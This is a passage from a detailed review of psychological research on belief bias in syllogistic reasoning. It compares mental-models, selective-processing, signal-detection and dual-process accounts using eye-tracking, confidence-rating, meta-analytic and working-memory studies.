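For the invalid cigarette argument, the default answer is "yes". A person who reasons further looks for a model in which some addictive things are not cigarettes, finds Model 1, and still answers "yes". For the valid argument, the default answer is "no". A person who reasons further looks for a model in which every cigarette is addictive, can't find one, and changes the answer to "yes". The account therefore predicts that people will disagree about the valid argument, which they do.

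If half of the people give the default answer and the other half reason without mistakes, acceptance rates under this account should be 100 per cent for valid believable problems, 50 for valid unbelievable, 100 for invalid believable and 0 for invalid unbelievable. The rates in the first 1983 experiment were close, at 92, 46, 92 and 8 per cent.

The same assumptions can explain Newstead and colleagues' determinate problems. When the premises rule out a believable conclusion, people who look for a model in which it is true will fail, so only those who give the default answer accept it. The predicted acceptance rates for valid arguments become 100% when the conclusion is believable and 50% when it is unbelievable. For invalid arguments, they become 50% and 0%. Belief has the same 50-point effect in both cases, so there is no interaction between belief and validity.

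The predictions of the four main accounts are easier to compare side by side:

| Account | Answer to the invalid believable problem | Answer to the valid unbelievable problem | What should take people longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Yes, without checking | Yes, after checking | Unbelievable conclusions |
| Misinterpreted necessity | Yes, because the conclusion is possible and believable | Yes, because it follows | Invalid arguments |
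| Mental models | Yes, after one model | Yes, after a failed search for a counterexample | Unbelievable conclusions |
| Selective processing | Yes, by default or after finding a confirming model | No by default, but yes after a failed search for a refuting model | Neither believable nor unbelievable conclusions in particular |

All four accounts predict that people will accept invalid believable arguments as readily as valid believable ones. People did so in the first 1983 experiment, but not in the second or third. On Stupple and Ball's harder problems, they also accepted more of the valid believable arguments (88 per cent) than of the invalid believable ones (61 per cent). Some people must therefore be looking for counterexamples to conclusions they believe, and none of the accounts in its basic form explains why.

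### Where people spend their time

Acceptance rates alone are unlikely to show which account is correct. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, analysed acceptance rates from 22 studies and concluded that the data contain too little information to distinguish the accounts. How long people look at each part of a problem is another kind of evidence.

Ball and Quayle recorded the eye movements of 20 students and could use the recordings from 17. They compared how long each student looked at the premises before and after first looking at the conclusion. Students did not go back to the premises for longer when the conclusion was unbelievable, although they should have if disbelief starts a search for counterexamples. They spent more time on the premises after seeing the conclusion than before it when the argument was invalid, and slightly less when it was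 valid. Ball and Quayle took this as support for their idea that invalid arguments put more strain on working memory.

The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed an effect of belief. The valid problems also put a "some" premise before a "no" premise, while the invalid problems reversed that order, which might explain some of the difference in reading time.

Ball, Phillips and colleagues (2006) reached a different conclusion from another eye-movement experiment, in *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning*. They argued that the time people spent on the premises favoured selective processing over two other explanations, that people search for counterexamples or that they fall back on belief when uncertain. According to Stupple and Ball, people spent more time on problems with believable conclusions. A 2003 study by Thompson and colleagues, which measured only the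 total time per problem, found the same.

That result is the reverse of what selective scrutiny predicts, and it also fits poorly with the original mental-models account. It doesn't clearly support selective processing either, since that account gives no particular reason for believable conclusions to take longer. Stupple and Ball also noticed that the 2006 experiment had the same flaw in its premises as the 1999 one.

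Stupple and Ball's own experiment removed the flaw by using both orders of premises in valid and invalid problems. A computer screen hid each statement until the student clicked on it, and hid it again when the mouse moved away. Believability had no overall effect on how long students looked at the premises. Stupple and Ball warned against reading much into this, because the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect.

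Stupple and Ball found that students spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments than on those of valid ones, as misinterpreted necessity and Quayle and Ball's account both predict. Students also spent longer on problems where logic and belief conflicted than on problems where they agreed. Stupple and Ball thought the best explanation was that people evaluate logic and belief at the same time, and need extra time when the results clash.

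The most telling result is that students spent longer on the premises when a believable conclusion didn't follow than when it did (p = .001). People who accept believable conclusions on sight, or who stop at the first model that fits, would have no reason to do this. At least some students must have noticed that something was wrong with an argument whose conclusion they believed.

In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided participants into three groups by how often their answers agreed with logic, and compared how long the groups took. The low-logic group had the strongest belief bias and answered quickly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the study, this group spent about the same time on every kind of problem. The medium-logic group was slower and took somewhat longer over invalid problems with believable conclusions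 than over the others. The high-logic group showed little belief bias and took significantly longer over invalid believable problems than over any other kind.

These results fit selective processing fairly well. The low-logic group seems mostly to have given default answers. Selective scrutiny doesn't describe even this group, since its members spent no extra time on unbelievable conclusions. The medium-logic group reasoned more, but belief influenced the direction of their reasoning. The high-logic group kept working on believable conclusions when a single confirming model would have allowed them to stop. The basic account leaves this out, so Stupple and colleagues proposed a small amendment to allow for people who aren't satisfied with an answer that is just good enough.

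The amendment accounts for the people who reject invalid believable arguments, though it partly describes them instead of explaining what makes them keep reasoning. The study also can't show that taking longer causes better answers, because the researchers grouped people by accuracy. People who are good at logic may both notice more problems and be more willing to spend time on them.

There is also little in any of these accounts about whether people believe the premises. Solcz found belief bias on syllogisms of this type only when the premises were believable or when participants were told to assume that unbelievable premises were true. Evans and colleagues gave the same instruction in 1983, which may be why they found belief bias even with premises as odd as "no addictive things are inexpensive". Solcz's eye-tracking results suggest that people judge the premises before they start reasoning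 about the conclusion. If so, people don't always begin with the conclusion, although both selective scrutiny and selective processing assume that they do.

The evidence clearly rules out only selective scrutiny as a general explanation. The misinterpreted necessity account correctly predicts that belief matters most when the premises leave a conclusion open, but misunderstanding of the word "necessarily" is not the main reason. Selective processing keeps the idea of mental models and, with its amendment, explains more of the answers and response times than its rivals do. However, Stupple and Ball's results on conflict problems fit simultaneous evaluation of logic and belief at least as well. All these accounts assume that people reason differently about believable and unbelievable conclusions, which Trippas and colleagues have since challenged.

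## Worse reasoning or a lower bar for acceptance

Most psychologists took the belief-by-logic interaction to mean that people reason less well about conclusions they believe. But people may reason equally well whether or not they believe a conclusion, and accept weaker arguments for the ones they believe. If so, they will accept more valid arguments and more invalid ones for those conclusions. These increases will be unequal, which can produce the interaction.

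Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which began in radar research. Trippas gives the example of a doctor looking for tumours on X-rays. A doctor who finds nearly all of them may be good at reading X-rays, or may just say "tumour" very often. To find out which, we need to know how often the doctor says "tumour" about healthy patients.

### Argument strength and the response criterion

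Researchers apply the theory to syllogisms by assuming that each argument gives a person an impression of its strength, which they place on a single scale. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones.

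A person calls an argument valid if its strength exceeds a certain point on the scale, called the response criterion. A more lenient person has a lower criterion and accepts more arguments. This raises both the hit rate, which is the proportion of valid arguments they accept, and the false-alarm rate, which is the proportion of invalid arguments they accept.

Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations:

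d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of valid arguments and 50 per cent of invalid ones therefore has a d' of 1. So does a stricter person who accepts 50 per cent of valid arguments and 16 per cent of invalid ones. A d' of 0 means a person can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. With a d' of 1 and a criterion midway between the curves, a person gets 69 per cent of answers right.

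Now suppose that a person has a d' of 1 for every argument, but uses a lower criterion when the conclusion is believable. The acceptance rates, in per cent, might be:

| Conclusion | Criterion | Invalid arguments accepted | Valid arguments accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | Lenient | 70 | 94 | 24 |
| Unbelievable | Strict | 20 | 56 | 36 |

The shift in criterion alone produces the interaction of a little over 12 points. As the criterion falls, the hit rate approaches its limit of 100 per cent and can rise only slightly, while the false-alarm rate can still rise substantially. Anyone who looked only at the gaps between the two rates would therefore conclude that this person reasons better about unbelievable conclusions.

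Researchers often plot this on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The points for all possible criteria form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a d' of 1, the curve passes through (.07, .31), (.20, .56), (.50, .84) and (.70, .94). A higher d' gives a curve nearer the top left corner. Two conditions that differ only in the criterion fall at different points on the same curve.

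Comparing raw gaps assumes that the ROC is a straight line. If the gap measures reasoning, it must stay the same when people become more lenient but reason equally well, so their hit rate must always equal their false-alarm rate plus a constant. This can't always be true, because someone with a gap of 50 points who became lenient enough to accept 60 per cent of invalid arguments would have to accept 110 per cent of valid ones.

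### The 1983 figures again

In the second 1983 experiment, the hit rate for believable conclusions was .86 and the false-alarm rate .66, so d' is 1.08 − 0.41, or 0.67. For unbelievable conclusions, with rates of .62 and .13, d' is 1.43. The difference therefore doesn't go away when d' replaces the raw gap, and the same is true of the other experiments with these materials:

| Experiment | d', believable | d', unbelievable |
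|---|---|---|
| 1983, first | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 1983, second | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 1983, third | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Lambell and colleagues, 1999 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

Each of these differences is imprecise. The second experiment had only 64 answers for each kind of problem. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error on the difference of 0.76 is about ±0.7, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. But the differences are in the same direction in all four experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

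Pooling is a more serious problem. Each person gave too few answers to calculate an individual d', so the figures above treat everyone as a single reasoner. Trippas and colleagues illustrate how this can mislead with two people who both have a d' of 1. One is strict and accepts 31 per cent of valid arguments and 7 per cent of invalid ones. The other is lenient and accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Their average rates are 57 and 28 per cent, which give a d' of only 0.76. The result is lower because the pairs of rates that give a d' of 1 lie on a curve that bows upward, and the average of two points on such a curve falls below it.

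If people differ more in how lenient they are towards believable conclusions than towards unbelievable ones, pooling will therefore make them look worse at reasoning about believable conclusions. This could matter a lot in the 1983 data. Suppose half of the people in the second experiment accepted every believable conclusion. To produce the pooled figures, the other half must have accepted 72 per cent of the valid arguments and 32 per cent of the invalid ones, which gives them a d' of 1.05 rather than the pooled 0.67.

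People who accepted every conclusion would be hard to classify, because their answers would be the same whether they had an extremely low criterion for acceptance or had not looked at the premises at all, as the selective scrutiny account holds.

### Detecting or guessing

Klauer and colleagues tried in 2000 to separate reasoning from response bias with a different kind of model, called a multinomial model. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, explain how it works. With probability r, a person works out whether the argument is valid and gives the right answer. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "valid" with probability g. This gives:

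hit rate = r + (1 − r)g

false-alarm rate = (1 − r)g

If r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, subtracting the second line from the first leaves r. If this model is correct, the raw gap therefore measures reasoning. People in the second 1983 experiment would then have worked out the answer to 20 per cent of problems with believable conclusions and 49 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. When they guessed, they would have said "valid" about 83 per cent of the time for believable conclusions and 25 per cent for unbelievable ones.

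But valid arguments may be easier or harder to recognise than invalid ones, so Klauer and colleagues allowed r to differ between the two. The model then has three unknowns for each level of believability, and an ordinary experiment gives only two acceptance rates. To get more data, they divided participants into three groups and told them that a sixth, half or five sixths of the problems were valid, depending on the group. They assumed that these instructions would change how people guessed but not how they reasoned.

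Klauer and colleagues found that belief affected both reasoning and guessing, which they explained with a version of selective processing theory. This agreed with the established view. However, because each person belonged to only one of the three groups, they had to pool the data and could not allow for differences between individuals.

### The dispute over confidence ratings

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged both the multinomial model and the conclusion in 2010. To see the shape of the ROC, they needed several points on the same curve, so they asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 3 after each answer of "valid" or "invalid". Together, the answer and the rating make a six-point scale from very sure the argument is invalid to very sure it is valid. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the hit and false-alarm rates for a very strict criterion. Adding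 the next most confident answers gives the rates for a more lenient one, and so on along the scale.

According to Trippas, the acceptance rates showed the usual belief-by-logic interaction. But the ROCs were curved, as signal detection theory predicts, whereas comparing raw gaps in acceptance rates requires them to be straight. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions also seemed to lie on the same curve, with the believable ones further to the right. Dube and colleagues concluded that the interaction was a statistical artefact and that belief bias was purely a response bias. If they were right, nearly all the theories of the previous thirty years had tried to explain an effect on reasoning that didn't exist.

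*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) describes a 2011 reply by Klauer and Kellen, who argued that a multinomial model doesn't have to predict a straight ROC. Someone who has worked out that an argument is valid may still report only moderate confidence, which is enough to bend a curve based on confidence ratings. Their revised model fitted the data better than the signal detection model, and it showed belief affecting both reasoning and response bias.

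Dube and colleagues responded with simulations, arguing that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible. A flexible enough model can fit many patterns, including ones that arise by chance. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the signal detection model is true. The two sides disagreed about what happens in a person's mind before they answer, and the confidence ratings were consistent with more than one possibility.

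Winiger and colleagues later simplified the test of the multinomial model by adding "I don't know" to the usual answers, "yes" and "no". The extra answer provides enough information to estimate all the model's unknowns without confidence ratings or separate groups. They gave eight problems each to 354 people online. When people guessed between "yes" and "no", they said "yes" about 70 per cent of the time for believable conclusions and about 40 per cent for unbelievable ones. The evidence on whether belief also affected reasoning was inconclusive, but Winiger and colleagues thought any such effect was probably small, given the size of their sample.

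Their result supports Dube and colleagues' view of response bias, but it doesn't rule out an effect of belief on reasoning. The model treats any response that doesn't come from correct reasoning as a guess. If belief leads a person to reason their way to a wrong "yes", as selective processing theory allows, the analysis would record the mistake as a tendency to guess "yes".

### Lowering the bar or strengthening the argument

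A shift along the ROC is also ambiguous within signal detection theory. People might use a lower criterion for believable conclusions, or believable conclusions might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger to them. Moving the criterion half a standard deviation to the left produces the same acceptance rates as moving both bell curves half a standard deviation to the right.

Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, raised this objection to *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT*. That paper had analysed arguments based on statements such as "If oil prices continue to rise, then UK petrol prices will rise", and believability had seemed to change the criterion but not discriminability. Singmann and Kellen pointed out that the analysis had fixed the average strength of invalid arguments at the same value for believable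 and unbelievable statements, so any overall difference in strength would have shown up as a difference in the criterion. They also thought it implausible that people would keep changing their criterion from one problem to the next, because memory research suggests that people tend not to.

People who lower their criterion for believable conclusions know that an argument is weak but accept it anyway. If a believable conclusion instead makes the argument seem stronger to them, they have misjudged it, even though they are still just as good at ranking valid arguments above invalid ones.

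Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to settle the question by giving believable and unbelievable conclusions to different people. Each conclusion related a category to one of its members, such as "Some drinks are not beers" or "Some beers are not drinks", and the premises linked them through a nonsense word so that people would have no beliefs about the premises. In the first experiment, 38 students judged both kinds of conclusion. In the second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The percentages they accepted were:

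| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same students | 83 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| Different students | 82 | 75 | 58 | 34 |

Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if believable arguments simply seem stronger, the effect should disappear when one group of students sees only believable conclusions and another sees only unbelievable ones. The first group would find all its arguments stronger, but would have no reason to set its criterion differently relative to those arguments than the second group, so the two groups should accept arguments at the same rates. Instead, believability raised average acceptance by about 15 points in both experiments.

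They also fitted a signal detection model that treated the answer and the confidence rating as separate steps. The model fitted about equally well when they held discriminability equal for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but much worse when they held the criterion equal. Using the same pair of designs, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) also concluded in *Belief bias is response bias* that people require less evidence to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable.

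This is good evidence for a change of criterion, but the inference depends on people adjusting their criterion to the arguments they see. They may instead have a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem. All the students first practised on four abstract problems, which could have given both groups the same standard. If they kept that standard, the group with believable conclusions would accept more arguments just because the arguments seemed stronger, and the effect would remain.

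The finding of equal discriminability in the second experiment also depends on the fuller model. Applying the simple formula for d' to the acceptance rates in the table gives 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. In the first experiment the values are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.89. These figures have the problems of pooled data, but they make the between-groups result less clear-cut than the model's fit indicates.

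### Twenty-two studies together

Trippas and colleagues addressed the problem of pooling in 2018 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 993 people (a different set from the 22 studies Klauer and colleagues analysed in 2000). The data included every individual answer and confidence rating. Their statistical model estimated each person's criteria and discriminability separately, using what people had in common to make those estimates more reliable. It also allowed for differences between studies and between forms of syllogism.

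The first question was whether the simple d' formula is reliable. The formula assumes that impressions of valid arguments vary as much as impressions of invalid ones, so that the two bell curves are equally wide. Dube and colleagues had found that the widths differed. Simulations by Heit and Rotello in 2014 suggested that d' is only slightly better than the raw gap when the widths differ. If so, researchers would have had to repeat decades of work with confidence ratings.

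In the meta-analysis, the curve for valid arguments was 1.06 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones when conclusions were believable, and 1.09 times as wide when they were unbelievable. Neither ratio differed reliably from 1. When Trippas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and deliberately ignored differences between people, the second ratio rose to 1.21, and equal widths no longer fitted the data. The unequal widths in earlier work may therefore have resulted from pooling data across people.

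They tested whether the ROC is symmetrical, as equal widths imply, with an online experiment that did not use confidence ratings. The 125 participants saw two, three or four abstract syllogisms at once. In one part they had to pick the only valid argument, and in the other the only invalid one. If the ROC is symmetrical, both tasks should be equally hard. People found the valid argument 64 per cent of the time with two options, 43 per cent with three and 38 per cent with four. They found the invalid one 60, 43 and 34 per cent of the time. The small differences were consistent with a symmetrical ROC. The experiment supports the use of d', but it doesn't test whether belief changes d', because the arguments were abstract.

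The main result was that belief made almost no difference to discriminability. Trippas and colleagues measured it with d_a, a version of d' that allows for distributions of unequal width. It was .62 for believable conclusions (95 per cent interval .46 to .78) and .67 for unbelievable ones (.52 to .83). They also calculated that a difference of practically zero, defined as between −.01 and .01, was about seven times as probable after seeing the data as before.

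People were more willing to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Relative to people's criteria for acceptance, these arguments were a little over half a standard deviation stronger than those with unbelievable conclusions, and the difference was similar for valid and invalid arguments. This could be because people lowered their criteria when conclusions were believable or because they found the arguments more convincing.

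The meta-analysis is the best evidence that, on average, belief bias is mostly response bias. But its intervals are wide enough to allow a modest difference in discriminability, and 21 of the 22 studies drew their syllogisms from the same 16 forms. People in these studies judged between 16 and 64 problems each, whereas Klauer and colleagues sometimes used as few as eight. Trippas and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently when they expect a long series of problems, which could partly explain why Klauer and colleagues found an effect on reasoning. The same tendency might also help explain the large differences in the 1983 data, where people solved only a few problems.

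### Ability and the effect on discriminability

An average close to zero can also hide differences between people. Trippas and colleagues examined one of the larger studies in the meta-analysis, in which 182 students had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers would take to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. Many people say 5 days, but each worker needs 100 days to make a widget, so the answer is 100 days.

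The 111 students who answered at least one question correctly had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. If their criterion were midway between the curves, they would correctly judge about 75 per cent of arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 68 per cent of those with believable ones. The 71 students who got every question wrong had a d' of 0.49 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.55 for believable ones, or about 60 and 61 per cent correct, so believability made no clear difference to how well they reasoned.

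*Better but still biased* (Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues, 2015) first reported the study. When the conclusion was believable, the students as a whole accepted 84 per cent of valid arguments and 61 per cent of invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 63 and 33 per cent. These figures give a d' of 0.72 for believable conclusions and 0.77 for unbelievable ones, a negligible difference. Pooling the students hid a difference in reasoning here, whereas pooling may have exaggerated one in the 1983 data.

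Trippas and colleagues suggested in 2018 that more reflective people might search for counterexamples to conclusions they doubt, as the mental models account proposes, while others find unbelievable material harder to work with, as Guyote and Sternberg had proposed. The two effects could then cancel out, but the study's data support only the first. The less reflective students did worse on unbelievable conclusions, but the difference was tiny and could easily be chance. It was also too small to cancel the advantage of nearly half a standard deviation among the more reflective students, who were the larger group.

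A better explanation for the near-zero average may be that many of the studies used conditions in which the advantage disappears. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when people had only ten seconds to answer and among people with lower cognitive ability. The 2018 meta-analysis included the simple problems and the timed answers.

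Reading difficulty may have a similar effect. In a 2014 experiment, Trippas, Handley and Verde gave 76 students 64 syllogisms each and measured their cognitive ability with a test of abstract patterns. Half of the students read the syllogisms in a clear font and half in a pale, ornate one. Higher-ability students who read the clear font had a d_a of 1.48 for unbelievable conclusions and 1.00 for believable ones. For those who read the difficult font, the values were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.74. Lower-ability students also showed little difference with the clear font, at 0.60 and 0.56. The higher-ability, clear-font group contained only 16 people, so the exact size of its advantage on unbelievable conclusions is uncertain, but the pattern matches that of the earlier experiments.

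Belief had a larger effect on accuracy among higher-ability students, but a smaller effect on their willingness to accept an argument (response bias). Their criterion for unbelievable conclusions was 0.42 higher than their criterion for believable ones, compared with a difference of 1.06 in the lower-ability group.

*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports five experiments in which people saw two syllogisms and had to decide which was valid. Because they had to choose exactly one, a general readiness to say "valid" couldn't affect the result. The first two experiments found no belief bias. In the third, people could see only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. The last two experiments repeated this result and found that it depended on cognitive ability and on how inclined people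 were to think analytically. The effect on reasoning therefore doesn't depend on confidence ratings or on assumptions about ROCs, though it does depend on how the arguments are presented.

People who score well on ability tests also tend to be more willing to think a problem through, so either trait could explain why better reasoners do well on unbelievable conclusions. Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues tried to separate the two in a 2015 study. Ability should be the stronger predictor if better reasoners do well because their thinking is of higher quality, whereas willingness should be if they do well because they put more thought into those conclusions. The researchers measured this willingness, which they called thinking style, with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. They measured ability with tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and the use of statistical information that have no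 such answer.

They concluded that thinking style accounted for the link between ability and better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. Style and ability can't be perfectly separated, because the problems used to measure style also take some ability to solve. Still, the result suggests that disbelief improves reasoning mainly in people willing to make an effort, and that these people make less effort when they already believe the conclusion.

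## The dual-process account of fast belief and slow logic

Many psychologists explain belief bias as a conflict between two kinds of thinking. One quickly produces an answer based on belief, and the other can work out more slowly whether the argument is valid. This idea applies to much more than syllogisms, but belief bias is one of its standard examples. It would also explain why disbelief seems to improve reasoning mainly in people who are willing to make an effort.

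### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Older versions of the theory listed many differences between two kinds of thinking. One was fast, unconscious, automatic and associative, and the other was slow, conscious, controlled and rule-based. Critics objected that the features in each list often don't occur together. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, largely agreed and shortened the definition. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it, and it needs little working memory. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and lets people reason about a supposition without confusing it with what they believe, which Evans and Stanovich call cognitive decoupling.

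The cigarette problems need decoupling. A person has to treat "no addictive things are inexpensive" as true while knowing that coffee is cheap.

On this definition, speed and error are typical of Type 1 processing but do not define it. Type 1 processing can give the right answer, as it does on every belief-bias problem where logic and belief agree, and Type 2 processing can go wrong. Evans and Stanovich also stopped using the popular names "System 1" and "System 2", because Type 1 processing includes many unrelated things, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills, and no single brain system produces them all.

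### A default answer and a chance to replace it

Evans and Stanovich favour a default-interventionist model. When a person reads the conclusion "Some addictive things are not cigarettes", general knowledge makes it seem true, so the default answer is "yes". The person may give that answer without further thought or start to reason about the premises. Someone who reasons far enough will see that the conclusion doesn't follow, and must then hold back the "yes" and answer "no".

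Whether people reconsider their first answer depends on their time, working memory and inclination to check, and on how right the answer feels. Evans and Stanovich report that people who are confident in their first answer spend less time reconsidering it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Selective processing theory is a model of this kind, in which belief also directs the slower reasoning. Other dual-process theorists, such as Sloman, think both kinds of processing start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict could be settled, and that people have too little working memory to reason carefully about everything.

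A simplified version of the default-interventionist model assumes that people reason correctly about some proportion of problems and answer the rest by belief. It predicts that they will get every problem right when logic and belief agree, but will get conflict problems right only when they reason. The effect of logic on acceptance will then equal the proportion of problems they reason about, and the effect of belief will equal the remainder.

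Now suppose that a distraction makes people do worse. They might reason less often and rely more on belief, or they might just guess more. These possibilities give different results, shown here in percentages and percentage points:

| | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Effect of logic | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distraction: people reason about 50 per cent of problems | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
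| Less reasoning: people reason about 30 per cent | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| More guessing: 40 per cent of answers become coin tosses | 80 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

A time limit or a second task should therefore make belief bias larger while making people less logical, and should do its damage on conflict problems. People with more working memory, or more inclination to think things through, should do better on conflict problems but no better on the others. (Real people also make mistakes when they reason, so no-conflict accuracy never quite reaches 100 per cent. This version also leaves out the belief-by-logic interaction, which requires something extra, such as the biased search in selective processing theory.)

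Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that belief bias shows only a conflict between two rules. In reply, Evans and Stanovich conceded that acceptance rates alone can show only that two things influence people's answers. But they argued that if time pressure and distraction weaken the influence of logic and strengthen that of belief, rather than just making people guess, the two influences probably depend on different resources.

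### Time limits and memory load

In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared people who had to judge each syllogism within 10 seconds with people who had no time limit. The time limit substantially reduced the number of logically correct answers and substantially increased belief bias.

The model can also explain why believability no longer affected accuracy when Trippas and colleagues imposed the same limit. People may simply tend to accept believable conclusions by default, and only slower reasoning can be better for some conclusions than for others.

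But a deadline also leaves less time for reading. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys kept people's working memory busy instead. In Leuven, 308 psychology students each judged eight of Markovits and Nantel's syllogisms, four of them conflict problems. Before each syllogism, one group saw four scattered dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and had to reproduce the pattern after answering. Another group had an easier pattern of three dots in a row, and the rest had no dots to remember.

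The dot memory task had no detectable effect on accuracy on problems without a conflict. On conflict problems, accuracy fell steadily as the task got harder. De Neys argued that trouble with reading could not explain this drop, since students had to read and understand both kinds of problem.

De Neys had also measured each student's working memory capacity by having them remember words while checking sums. If people with low capacity judge conflict problems only by belief, remembering the dots should not affect them, because they have no reasoning to disrupt. But with the harder pattern, accuracy on conflict problems was 22 per cent lower in the third of students with the least capacity, 16 per cent lower in the middle third and 13 per cent lower in the top third. These three figures did not differ significantly. Still, the students with the least capacity evidently do try to reason, and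 remembering the dots disrupts their reasoning.

These results look like the "less reasoning" row of the table. They are weaker evidence that belief-based answers need no working memory at all. Students could get a no-conflict problem right by using either logic or belief, so the result shows only that at least one of these still worked while they held four dots in memory.

A single kind of processing could also produce a larger effect of belief and a smaller effect of logic. Suppose people judge every argument on a single scale of strength, with a criterion half a standard deviation below the midpoint for believable conclusions and half a standard deviation above it for unbelievable ones. If d' falls from 2 to 1 and the criteria stay the same, the effect of logic drops from 62 percentage points to 34, and the effect of belief rises from 24 to 34. So increased belief bias under time pressure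 is not enough to support the dual-process account. On this single scale, however, accuracy on no-conflict problems should also fall, from 93 to 84 per cent. De Neys found no sign of that in the memory experiment, which is therefore better evidence for the dual-process account.

### Working memory capacity

Tests of the prediction about capacity have had mixed results. In *Individual Differences in Rational Thinking Time*, De Neys and Dieussaert (2005) gave the same eight syllogisms to students with no time limit or memory task and analysed the answers of 194 of them. On average, students solved 3.54 of the 4 no-conflict problems and 2.59 of the 4 conflict problems. Working memory capacity correlated with accuracy on the conflict problems (r = .24) but not on the no-conflict problems (r = .01), as the model predicts.

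Students with more capacity also took longer over conflict problems (r = .20), which suggests that they reasoned more. The correlation with time on no-conflict problems was .11 and not significant. The two correlations are close, though, and this comparison doesn't show that they differ.

De Neys and Dieussaert also looked at how long students took to give wrong answers. When students with high capacity got a conflict problem wrong, they had spent about 2.2 seconds longer on it than on the no-conflict problems they got right. Students with low capacity showed no such delay. A belief-based answer can therefore follow an attempt at reasoning.

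Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, doubted that working memory capacity protects specifically against belief bias. Some earlier studies had used only conflict problems, and people who are better at syllogisms in general will do better on those too. Robison and Unsworth therefore gave 157 students 16 syllogisms, four of each kind, and measured their working memory capacity with three tests. They then repeated the experiment with another 122 students, adding syllogisms about imaginary things such as weebles and greebles.

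Both experiments showed clear belief bias. In the first, students got 88 per cent of no-conflict problems and 56 per cent of conflict problems right. In the second, they got about 82 and 62 per cent right. Students with more capacity were more accurate overall (r = .23 and .31), but the size of their belief bias was unrelated to capacity, whether the researchers measured it against no-conflict problems or against the nonsense ones. In a Bayesian analysis, the accuracy data were about six times as probable if capacity and belief bias were unrelated as if they were related. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the ratio was about nine.

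Robison and Unsworth suggested that the 2006 study may have found a link because it split students into three groups and combined results with and without the memory task. Those choices can't explain the 2005 result, which came from ordinary correlations and involved no memory task. Measurement error may partly explain the conflicting results. A person's belief bias is the difference between two scores, each based on a handful of answers, and such differences are unreliable enough to hide a modest correlation.

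Robison and Unsworth's response times are also inconclusive. They report that students were slower when logic and belief conflicted, but their averages for the first experiment show the opposite, at about 445 milliseconds per syllable with a conflict and 528 without. Students who took longer in that experiment were more accurate on conflict problems (r = .32) but not on the others (r = .03). Slower thinking does seem to help where the model predicts it should, even if working memory capacity doesn't distinguish the people who benefit.

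### Thinking style

In Stanovich's version of the theory, cognitive ability limits how well people can carry out Type 2 processing, while thinking style affects whether they start it and how long they persist. Evans and Stanovich describe a 2010 study in which people of higher ability suppressed the influence of belief only when the instructions told them to reason logically.

Pennycook and colleagues used response times as a measure of thinking style. They gave 91 psychology students at the University of Waterloo eight syllogisms, then had them rate how believable the conclusions were. The time students took on the ratings gave a rough measure of reading speed. Students who spent longer on the syllogisms were more accurate on conflict problems. The study's main aim was to compare religious believers with sceptics. Believers answered faster and did worse on conflict problems but not on the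 others. The link between religious belief and accuracy on conflict problems remained after the researchers controlled for vocabulary and response time.

This fits the idea that some people habitually reconsider their first answer. But the researchers measured analytic style by accuracy on conflict problems, so the study can't also show that an analytic style causes people to resist the influence of belief. The response times are more independent of that measure, although people may take longer for many reasons.

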